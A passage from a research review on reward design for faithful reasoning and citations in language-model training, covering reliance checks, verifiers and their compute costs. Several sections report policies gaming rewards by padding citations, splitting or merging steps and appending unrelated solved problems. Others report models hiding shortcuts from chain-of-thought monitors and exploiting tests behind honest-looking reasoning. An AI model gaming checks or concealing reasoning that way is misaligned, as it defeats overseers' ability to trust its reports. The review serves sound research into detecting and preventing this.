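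The model also declined fewer questions that it should not answer, with refusal rates on three sets of such questions falling from 68.7% to 64.9%, from 50.7% to 47.1% and from 7.6% to 4.0%. The researchers suggest that a model which relies more on its reasoning will give whatever answer that reasoning produces, even when the question has no answer.

These costs may be avoidable. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, kept the reward unchanged and altered how training updates the policy. In their most successful version, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update, so the policy learns less from shortcuts between question and answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training, and was equally accurate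 when there were none. But the hint appeared in the reasoning of about 90% of the responses that followed it, while under ordinary training this share fell over time.

Jia and colleagues also give a reason to distrust measures that remove the reasoning. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the reasoning changed the answer probabilities less for Qwen3-8B, so this measure ranked the model that acknowledged the hint more often as less dependent on its reasoning.

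### Credit for single steps

CRoS gives one score to the whole chain. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, estimate the importance of each step by making the model partly unlearn it. For each step, a program adjusts a copy of the model so that it is less likely to write that step after the preceding ones. It then stops the reasoning just before the step and compares the two models:

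*step credit = |log p(answer | earlier steps, original model) − log p(answer | earlier steps, altered model)|*

The answer is the one the original model gives at that point. The step isn't in the input, so the credit measures whether the computation behind it was already influencing that answer. This avoids a weakness of altering the text, which is that later steps may repeat the deleted information or correct the error. But the credit has no sign, so a step that works against the answer can score as highly as one that supports it.

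Unlearning every step during reinforcement learning would be slow, so the researchers did the unlearning in advance for 1,000 correct solutions per model. They labeled the top 40% of steps as important and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels from the text. During reinforcement learning, short correct solutions got a higher reward. For solutions with a positive advantage, the method reduced the advantage of unimportant steps to 50% or 70% of its original value. For correct solutions with a negative advantage, usually because they were long, it removed the penalty from the important steps.

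On six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 69.4% to 73.9%, while average response length fell from 6,557 tokens to 2,491. An earlier method with a similar length penalty but no step credit reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens. The step credit therefore seems to have shortened responses more than it improved accuracy. When Li and colleagues got their labels by altering the text of steps, accuracy was similar but the responses were longer.

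The predictor is in effect a PRM trained on the results of interventions. It can work from the text alone because the text often shows whether a step repeats a calculation or checks an answer already found. A PRM for cited steps would have no such clues about where a fact came from.

### How difficulty changes the result

Whether a model depends on its reasoning varies with how hard the question is for that model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then got the answer wrong on grade-school mathematics, exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

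| Model | Grade-school mathematics | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, the type of alteration mattered much less than the task. Changing a number made the answer wrong in 3.9% of cases on the grade-school problems but 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic. The DeepSeek model, trained to reason at length, recovered from errors much more often than the other two, and its pattern was less regular.

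The datasets probably differ less than the table suggests, because the program misread some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard and counted them as wrong. On a random sample that two people checked, the rates for Gemma were 0%, 15% and 24%.

A reward with a fixed threshold for dependence would therefore penalize a model on questions that are easy for it. GRPO partly avoids this because it compares answers to the same question, but a PRM that scores steps from many questions on one scale does not. Such a PRM would also need to account for a step's position, since altering an early step made Gemma's answer wrong in 33.5% of cases across all three datasets, compared with 22.5% for a late step.

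A low rate can also be a good sign. If the program changes "The bridge opened in 1932" to 1936 and the model corrects the year before subtracting, the answer stays at 68. A reward for dependence would penalize the model for that correction.

### From reasoning to cited evidence

None of these rewards can detect post-rationalization. Suppose a model recalls 1932 from memory, writes it down with a citation to passage 2, and subtracts it from 2000. If a program changes the year in that sentence to 1936 and the model continues with 64, the sentence clearly drove the answer, but the model may never have used passage 2. To test the whole path from passage to answer, a program would have to alter the passage and check whether the step changes, then alter the step and check whether the answer changes.

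Jia and Mu suggest that their test also represents retrieved text that appears in the middle of the reasoning. This is reasonable when a search tool inserts a passage there, since the model has to continue from words it did not write. But the test shows only whether wrong content in a passage would mislead the model, not whether the model's citations name the passages it used.

Scrambling has no obvious equivalent for sources. The order of retrieved passages shouldn't affect the answer, so a drop in the answer's probability after shuffling them would be a fault. Scrambling the steps may also work badly for reasoning that gathers facts. A model comparing the ages of two obscure bridges needs both opening years but can state them in either order, so swapping the two steps would hardly change the probability of its answer.

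The rewards for correct answers are easier to transfer. A developer could alter the passages, rank the correct answers in each group by how their cited steps respond, and give a small bonus by rank. Wrong answers would get nothing, as in CaRR.

Rewards based on removing evidence could favour unstable answers, as the rival rewards for cutting the reasoning did. Changing the evidence instead, for example by replacing 1932 with 1936 in a passage, leaves the model with a definite year to use. But this resembles Adding Mistakes, because a policy that rejects the false year would lose the reward. A developer who tries this should also measure how often the policy accepts false passages and wrong suggestions from users, since the CRoS policy became more likely to follow wrong hints even though its training included no planted errors.

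Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets another model predict what the policy would answer if the input were different. This may suit citations better. In the bridge example, the reasoning would have to let a reader predict whether the answer would change to 64 if passage 2 gave 1936. A policy that has memorised the date could then say so and keep its answer. In their experiments, the benefit for cues that favour an answer did not extend to cues that argue against one, so a policy trained this way might still be unreliable about passages that contradict what it has memorised.

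## Experiments on how models learn to game the checks

Policies have already gamed several of the rewards described above. CaRR's agents collected supported facts that had no link to the answer when the connectivity check was removed. Models trained to depend on images collapsed when the weight on that objective was too high, and policies rewarded for sensitivity to truncation wrote much shorter reasoning. In these cases the researchers could see the problem in lower accuracy or strange text. A policy could also game a check without losing accuracy, and detecting that requires an independent measure of what the check was meant to reward.

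### A task in which the right reasons are known

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute that measure exactly. The task uses access rules, which decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as sending an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the destination, and whether the message contains passwords or personal data. An ordered list of rules allows or blocks the request. The policy being trained reads the rules, the request and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. The reward depends on which features the explanation cites.

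A set of features is sufficient for a decision if fixing those features guarantees the same decision whatever values the others take. The set is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any one feature would remove the guarantee. Suppose a rule blocks every message that contains passwords, goes to a public website and comes from someone who hasn't logged in. Those three features can form a minimal sufficient reason, because the user's role or earlier violations can't change the outcome.

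A program can list every such reason without human labels or a judge, because there are only 124,416 possible requests. It computes the decision for every request, then goes through the 1,024 possible sets of features from smallest to largest. For each set, it looks at all the requests that match the current request on those features. If they all get the same decision, the set is sufficient, and if it contains no smaller sufficient set, it is also minimal.

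The reward combines two quantities:

- Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason gives the highest share.

*reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) − penalties*

Training penalizes excessive length and stating the wrong decision. Late in one training run, a policy explained why the rules had blocked an intern's email. It cited eight features, including the intern's role, the public destination and two earlier violations, but only three of the eight affected the decision. Precision was therefore 3/8, or 0.375, and recall was 1, so the reward, their harmonic mean, was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 = 0.55. Citing only the three relevant features would have scored 1, and citing just two of those would have scored 0.8.

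This definition also handles overdetermination. If a request breaks two separate rules, an explanation gets full marks for citing the features behind either rule or both. Altering one feature at a time could make it seem that none of them mattered, as with the leaflet and the newspaper that both gave the footbridge's opening year.

### Training against flawed versions of the check

Arunkumar and colleagues then replaced the exact verifier with flawed ones. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. They used prepared explanations, some precise, some incomplete, some padded with every feature and some wrong in other ways. A check of sufficiency alone, for example, gives full marks to the explanation with eight features, whose true score is 0.55, but not to the one with two of the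 three relevant features, whose true score is 0.8. It also gives the padded explanation the same score as a perfect one.

Qwen3-4B was trained against each verifier for 150 steps, using groups of eight answers and GRPO-style advantages. Before training, the policy's true score was 0.731 on 96 explanations under rules held out from training. In the table, a generous verifier scores the prepared explanations above their true quality on average, and a harsh one scores them below it. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs.

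| Verifier used for training | Bias | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | Generous | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Generous | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only (outcome) | Generous | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Similar features treated as one | Generous | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | Harsh | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
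| One rule missing | Harsh | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model lists the cited features | Harsh | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The exact reward raised the score to an average of 0.871. Under the sufficiency check, the reported score was 0.940 at the end of the first run, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The average number cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, while under the exact reward it fell to just under 4. The padded explanations contained fewer words than those at the start, so a monitor that only looked for longer answers would have missed the problem.

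The outcome reward failed in a different way. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight answers in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. The score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it started. Because the prompt included the decision, the rewards became identical sooner than they would on questions the policy has to answer for itself. But under GRPO this can happen with any question that a policy always gets right.

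The language model did no measurable harm, with a final score of 0.865. This is limited support for using judges, partly because it comes from a single run. The model also only had to list the features an explanation cited, and a program then compared the list with the true reasons. Judging cited answers is harder because the judge usually has to decide whether a source supports a claim.

### Generous and harsh verifiers

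To compare the two kinds of bias, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula

*damage = slope × selection error × share of steps with a training signal*

where damage is how far the final score falls below the average under the exact reward. The slope was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for harsh ones. In the first sufficiency run, 54.7% of steps had a signal, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. They fitted the slopes after the runs, so this agreement is not a prediction.

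Their explanation is that a generous verifier rewards some bad behavior that the policy can easily learn, such as citing everything, while a harsh one mostly withholds rewards from good behavior. But generous verifiers did more damage only when damage is measured per step with a signal. The recall-only check and the one with 15% random errors had almost the same selection error and did similar total damage (0.18 and about 0.21), but the recall-only check had a signal in only half of its steps.

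A generous verifier's errors are also harder for a developer to notice. The verifier with random errors gave scores below the true ones, which would prompt someone to investigate. The sufficiency check, however, gave near-perfect results as the explanations got worse.

The size of the damage did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program and repeated the experiment in eight configurations with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Across ten runs, the sufficiency check caused between 0.017 and 0.096 of damage, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. The damage was more than twice its standard error in seven of the ten runs. They ruled out the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision of the weights as explanations for the difference, and they couldn't fit a larger model on their hardware. One Phi model showed no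 clear damage after the usual 150 steps or after twice as many, although its citations kept increasing.

The direction of the bias effect held up better. The new slopes were 0.565 for generous verifiers and 0.175 for harsh ones, though the 95% interval for their ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The recall-only check caused 0.122 of damage in the new program, while 15% random errors caused less than 0.02 in both runs. This is fairly good evidence that a generous check leads to padding, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much harm to expect.

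### The right reasons and the model's own reasons

Even the exact verifier doesn't measure reliance. It scores whether the cited features are the true reasons for the rules' decision. The policy is given that decision in its prompt and only has to explain it, so the evidence it cites can't have led it to the decision. A model could get full marks by finding the rule that applies and copying its conditions. That is a good way to explain an access decision, but the score would be the same if the model had reached the same explanation another way.

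A model can still game reliance checks by padding its citations. If the check removes every cited passage and measures how much less likely the step becomes, a model can cite all the passages to be sure of including the important one. Citing more text similarly raised the *SelfCite* reward, and training on the highest-scoring citations nearly doubled their length. In the village footbridge example, citing all five retrieved passages would score at least as well as citing only the leaflet that gives the year.

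### Splitting, merging and adding steps

A policy can also change how it divides its reasoning into steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against PRMs that write a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. The model learned three exploits, depending on how the reward used these verdicts.

When the reward was only the PRM's final verdict, the model attempted the problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM approved the solution to the second problem and gave the response full reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, two of the PRMs were giving rewards of 1.0, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

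The second exploit was splitting. It appeared when they added the step verdicts to the reward:

*reward = 0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × final verdict*

The model began to break simple operations into many small steps. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later, spreading single additions over several steps. If two steps are wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps rises from 17/19 to 37/39, which adds about 0.02 to the reward. GRPO magnifies such small differences when the answers in a group are otherwise equal. Long solutions also made the PRM less accurate, and it marked only a few of their steps as wrong.

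The third exploit, merging, appeared when another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step then earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution, so the model put its whole solution into a single step. The PRM tended to approve the first part of that step, whatever followed. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this formula encouraged too few steps, while the previous one encouraged too many.

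Citation rewards are open to the same exploits. In the earlier example, a correct bridge answer with one supported claim out of two had a reward of 0.85. If the policy adds three easy, well-sourced claims about the bridge, four claims out of five have support and the reward rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, even though the answer still contains the unsupported claim about John Bradfield. CaRR is less exposed to this because it takes its list of facts from the question, so the policy can't add any. A policy could also merge an unsupported claim into the same sentence as a supported one, which would work if the verifier accepted the whole sentence.

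### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that verifiers accept claims that are only partly right. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three frontier models scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect training. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. When GPT-4o-mini disagreed, it was more often too generous than too strict.

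On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although its training reward had kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

The researchers also measured the share of a judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. A judge's accuracy before training can therefore overstate its later accuracy, because the policy learns to write the kinds of answer that the judge gets wrong.

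In about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, the answer satisfied only some of several required parts. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. Both kinds of error matter for citations. For example, a judge that only matches topics might accept a source for a sentence about a bridge's opening year and architect, even though the source gives only the year.

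Even with the strong judge, the criteria themselves caused a further problem. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, and very little rewarded avoiding errors. HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion, so the rise to 0.316 doesn't show whether the answers became better overall. The recall-only check has the same imbalance because it rewards the policy for including the right features but doesn't penalize it for including wrong ones.

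### Whether to reward private reasoning

Many models write private reasoning before the answer the user sees, and a developer has to decide whether a check should apply to both. People debating this often cite an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

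Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that was not part of any released model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though it is only one comparison. At the end of the first run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning.

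The same could happen with citations. The notes of CaRR's agents showed that they had settled on an answer before looking for a page to cite. If a reward penalized such notes, the agents might stop writing them but keep choosing citations the same way, and the developer would lose the clearest evidence of post-rationalization. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues more generally in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's final output, because training on the signal they use to detect misbehavior teaches the model to defeat that signal.

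On this view, checks should apply to the delivered answer and its citations. A reliance check suits this because a program can alter a passage and compare the cited sentences in the answers from before and after the change, without reading the private reasoning.

There is also a case for rewarding the reasoning, since developers who never scored it would give up gains in capability and behavior. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents under light optimization, and that the concealment came with heavier optimization. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, once the format rules were in place, the PRM that explained its verdicts raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on known answers. On the three sets where Rahman and colleagues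 compared this version with one that also used the verdicts on individual steps, the addition raised accuracy from 41.1% to 44.0%.

Rewarding a model when its answer depends on its reasoning may be safer than penalizing what the reasoning admits. Google's penalty applied to what the reasoning mentioned, so the model could easily avoid it by leaving things out. CRoS rewarded reasoning whose order mattered to the answer, regardless of its content, and the policy became more likely to acknowledge hints. However, CRoS did not reduce silent hint-following.

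Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it stays honest either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) reports that models trained with a penalty for moving away from the original model learned to exploit their tests while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This is possibly because such a penalty usually covers the reasoning too, and the original model would rarely have written about cheating. When GRPO makes a high-scoring response more likely, it also changes the private reasoning, even if the verifier saw only the answer.

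The evidence favors checking the delivered answer first, mainly because a developer can then compare it with reasoning that no check has directly penalized. This is less useful for search agents, whose intermediate turns are the reasoning. VERITAS and CIPO both reward those turns, and nobody appears to have tested whether this made their agents' notes less revealing.

### Which defences have been tested

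The best-tested defence is a precision term, which lowers the reward when the policy cites irrelevant features. In the access-rule task, the exact reward and the recall-only reward differ only in this term. The policy cited about 4 features and scored 0.871 on average with the term, compared with 7.4 features and 0.692 without it. The recall-only check also did more damage than the exact one in the second program.

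But how the term enters the reward matters. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on five real access policies not used in training. The model that had learned to pad its citations cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest combined score of the six models compared, at 0.779. These access policies have few features, so citing them all lowers precision only slightly. If two of three features matter, citing all three scores 0.8, while citing just one of the right ones scores 0.67. A developer with only three or four retrieved passages would have the same problem and might need a heavier penalty for each unnecessary citation.

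A precision term for reliance, which would penalize citing passages that the step didn't depend on, would also have to establish which cited passages mattered. Altering them one at a time would wrongly penalize a policy for citing both the leaflet and the newspaper if either was enough to support the step, because altering only one would leave the step unchanged. Minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of passages that support the step and include none that could be dropped, would avoid this problem. But computing them for a language model would mean running it on every combination of passages, and no training experiment has tried this.

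Researchers have tested control edits in measurements, but apparently not in a reward for relying on evidence. Khan and Bhuyan showed how much a missing control can distort a citation test. In training, a control should help most against policies that become unstable, because their answers also change after the control edit, and subtracting that change removes the gain. It helps less against padding, because a policy that cites every passage leaves no uncited passage to edit for comparison.

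Varying the alterations is meant to stop a policy from learning the particular edit the reward uses. The risk is real, because the results of Abbas and colleagues depended heavily on how far they moved the year. A policy rewarded only on small changes might learn to accept any nearby year but otherwise still ignore its sources. CRoS drew random orders and PAPO hid random parts of the image, though PAPO's models could still collapse. Neither experiment compared random alterations with a fixed one, so whether variety prevents gaming is untested.

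More evidence supports held-out probes, which are tests of the policy that play no part in its reward. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues detected the weak judge's errors while the training reward was still rising. They also found a probe that takes less compute, which compares how likely the policy is to write the same answers with and without the criteria in its prompt. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. They calculated this after training, so we don't yet know how well the probe would work as a rule for stopping.

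Arunkumar and colleagues similarly ran their final audit of selection error after the original runs but before the replication, and it correctly predicted which checks would lead to padding in the replication. Such an audit requires examples whose true quality is known. For reliance, a developer could make them by asking a model for the opening years of invented bridges, which appear only in the passage provided.

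The planting test would be a natural held-out probe for a policy trained on altered years, because the two tests fail in different ways. A policy that had only learned to copy whatever year a passage contained would do well on the altered years but might still move its citation to a passage with planted words. Ferreira and colleagues removed cues in the same way for training and evaluation, so their results can't rule out this kind of narrow learning. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy with one reliance check and tested it with another.

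## What the checks cost

A developer who uses a reliance check to monitor a policy can run it occasionally on a sample of answers. If the check is part of the reward, it has to run on every rollout (each complete response the policy writes during training), which takes a lot of computation. Noise also matters more, because the reward depends on single steps instead of an average.

### Counting the passes

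If a rollout has ten steps and each cites two of five retrieved passages, a support check makes 20 short comparisons, one between each step and each passage it cites.

A reliance check can keep the rollout's text and rescore it with altered evidence. In each scoring pass, the model reads the passages and the finished reasoning and assigns a probability to every step. Checking 20 citations separately takes 41 passes, with one for the original evidence, 20 that each remove one cited passage, and 20 for control edits. Removing each of the five passages only once takes 11 passes, including the original and five control edits.

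| Check | Work per rollout | Work for 8,000 rollouts | Tokens read per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 20 comparisons | 160,000 | 2,600 |
| Reliance, whole text | 11 passes | 88,000 | 8,800 |
| Reliance, step by step | 41 passes | 328,000 | 32,800 |

The last column assumes passages of 100 tokens and steps of 30, so each comparison processes 130 tokens and each scoring pass processes 800. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) estimates the computation in a pass as twice the model's parameter count times the number of tokens processed. By that estimate, the support check takes the least computation of the three if its verifier is no larger than the policy. If the verifier were more than about 3.4 times the policy's size, the check would take more computation than the 11 scoring passes.

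The 41 passes are worth running only if each edit is tailored to one step. A single pass without passage 2 gives the new probability of all ten steps, so removing passage 2 again for each step that cites it would repeat the same numbers. Tailoring helps when an earlier step has already copied the fact, because the 11-pass method will then miss a later step's dependence on the passage. A tailored edit can delete the fact from the earlier step too. A developer could run the 11 passes on everything and use tailored edits only for steps that repeat an earlier fact.

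Scoring the whole text also makes it feasible to test for overdetermination when there are few passages. Five passages have 32 possible subsets, so 32 passes, without control edits, would show how every step responds to every combination of passages. Twenty passages have more than a million subsets, which makes the test impractical.

### Rescoring, regenerating and what developers already spend

Regenerating the text takes longer than rescoring it, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time. A program must then match the new text to the old. Khan and Bhuyan looked for the new sentence that shared the most words with the original and required an overlap of at least 0.3. If the policy samples its words at random, the developer also has to repeat the run several times.

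For a simple fact, rescoring can closely approximate what the policy would have written instead, though it can't show the actual text. A program can change the year in passage 2 to 1936, score the original sentence once with 1932 and once with 1936, and check which version now scores higher under the model.

Published training methods show the same difference in compute. Yu and colleagues trained their CRoS policy for 300 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, for a total of 76,800 rollouts. CRoS takes three scoring passes for each correct answer, so it needed at most 230,400 passes. The CIR reward takes 11 passes per rollout, one for each of ten cuts and one for the full reasoning, which is the same number as the less compute-intensive reliance check. In Early Answering, the policy generates five new answers of up to 128 tokens each. Adding Mistakes takes even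 more compute, because a frozen model writes five errors and the policy then continues its reasoning from each one.

Labeling data for ordinary PRMs can also take a lot of compute. The *Math-Shepherd* method generates eight completions after each step except the last, so a ten-step solution requires 72 completions, and 8,000 such solutions require 576,000. By comparison, 328,000 scoring passes is not an unusual amount of work. But a developer generates the labels only once, while a reliance reward adds computation to every new rollout.

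A reliance check used as a measurement can take very little compute. Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole planting study on the free tier of Kaggle, an online service that lends out older graphics processors (GPUs), and produced 36,690 scored results in 48 jobs. The 7,625 control reruns took about 10 GPU-hours, or just under five seconds each, for models with 7 billion parameters and answers of at most 300 tokens. At that speed, regenerating 88,000 answers would take about 115 GPU-hours, and 328,000 would take about 430. Larger models or longer reasoning would increase these times, though rescoring answers would be faster than regenerating them.

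### Estimating influence with fewer passes

Removing sources one at a time takes one pass per source plus one for the original text, so the compute required grows with the length of the input. *ContextCite* reduces the number of passes by removing about half of the sources at random in each one. After several passes, it fits a linear formula that predicts a statement's probability from which sources were present, and each source's weight estimates its influence. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.

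In one example with 98 sentences, 32 removals were enough. On three tasks, scores from 32 removals predicted the effects of removals at least as well as scores from removing sources one at a time. Using 32 passes does not reduce the work for short inputs, since that many would cover every subset of five passages. The benefit is also limited when each pass is long. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources through conversations with AI agents, uses 64 passes over the conversation for each *ContextCite* estimate.

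This method also has trouble with repeated facts. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to documents that repeated a required fact, the block of text listed as the evidence scored about a third as high as such a block did when it was the only source, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the copies was about normal. Adding up the scores of known copies would therefore give a sensible result, but a reward based on the cited passage alone would undervalue a good citation.

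Liu and colleagues still removed one source at a time but made the process faster. Model runs whose inputs differ only from the third passage onward can share the computation for the first two, which gave a speedup of about 1.6 times with almost no loss of accuracy. A program can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. This is a good approximation, because the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences.

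The largest savings came from using a smaller model to do the scoring. On multi-step questions, effects measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those for a 70-billion-parameter one. Using a 1-billion-parameter model lowered the correlation only to 0.88. Combined, these methods were over 300 times faster than plain removal and took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response.

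A smaller scorer can miss post-rationalization, however. A large policy may have memorized when a bridge opened while a small scorer hasn't, and the scorer will then rate the cited passage as essential. The high average correlations don't rule this out, because the two models are most likely to differ on memorized facts.

Using attention weights takes even less computation, because the model already computes them to determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it writes. Averaging them is unreliable. In the *ContextCite* experiments, the average came close to the removal-based scores for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore learned how much weight to give each attention head, one of the many components that compute attention weights. They removed random sources 32 times in each of 2,000 examples,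 which took about 64,000 passes, and fitted the head weights to predict the effects. After that, scoring a new text took less than half the time of one pass and was about as accurate as methods that use at least 32 removals.

For 8,000 rollouts, even the initial 64,000 passes are fewer than the 88,000 that the whole-text check needs. But the head weights are specific to one model, and training changes the policy, so a developer would have to keep testing the weights against real removals. The policy might also learn to attend to the cited passage without using it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attention can often be altered without much effect on the output.

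A new theoretical result suggests that long inputs need not be expensive. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, treat removal as something that can happen by degrees. Their algorithm measures how the output responds to slight changes in random combinations of sources, then extrapolates to the complete removal of each one. To estimate every effect to within an error proportional to *ε*, it needs a number of evaluations proportional to

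*√log(1/ε) / ε*

however many sources there are. The proof requires a stability condition, which roughly means that complicated interactions between sources have small effects. They also prove that no method using the same kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation computes derivatives, though, so it costs more than an ordinary pass. They tried the algorithm on a 1-billion-parameter model with 12 short paragraphs, where they say that removing each paragraph in turn may be faster.

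### The noise in a single result

A cheap check is of little use if its result is mostly chance. Take the flip rates from the video experiments of Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 9.7% for cited boxes and 4.5% for random ones. For two independent groups of answers, the standard formula for the size of each group is

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the flip rates. The factor 7.84 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would detect the difference. With 0.097 and 0.045, *n* is about 380.

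Each answer in the video experiments went through both kinds of masking, so the samples were not independent, which can reduce the number of answers needed. About 150 are enough if every answer that flips under random masking also flips under cited masking, but about 385 are needed if the two kinds of flip are unrelated. Using several answers to the same question raises the number again, because they tend to flip together. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy allowed for this by resampling whole questions. With about 2,500 items for each of five models, they estimated the difference at 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 6.0.

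An average over that many answers is good evidence about a model, but a single flip is weak evidence about a step. Random masking flips 4.5% of answers, nearly half the rate for cited boxes, so many of the flips under cited masking may come from masking itself. An answer that doesn't flip is not much more informative, since about 90% of correct answers stayed correct when their cited boxes were masked.

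Flips can still be useful as a reward. Training averages over many rollouts, so random errors, unlike systematic ones, partly cancel out and mainly slow the policy's learning.

Changes in probability are more informative than flips, which show only whether the change was large enough to alter the answer. Suppose the model has two possible answers. If removing a passage lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.60, the log-probability falls by 0.49 but the answer stays the same. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the answer, even though the log-probability falls by only 0.08. Yu and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring probabilities in CRoS.

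By a rough calculation, measuring the changes themselves instead of recording only flips would reduce the number of answers needed per group from 380 to about 106. This assumes that the changes follow a bell curve and that only the largest 7%, the average of the two rates above, cause flips. Under those assumptions, recording only flips discards about 72% of the information about the average change. Real changes won't follow a bell curve exactly, and probabilities also respond to wording, so a developer should expect a smaller gain.

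### When random spot checks deter

A developer can also save computation by checking only some steps, chosen at random after the policy has written them. Suppose a false citation, meaning one that names a passage the step did not rely on, earns the policy an extra reward *b* compared with an honest step. The program checks a share *q* of the steps. It flags a false citation with probability *d* and an honest one with probability *f*, and each flag costs the policy a penalty *L*. The expected rewards, apart from what both have in common, are

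*false citation: b − q × d × L*

*honest citation: −q × f × L*

The honest citation has the higher expected reward when

*q × (d − f) × L > b*

If the check flags honest steps as often as false ones, *d* − *f* is zero and no amount of checking helps.

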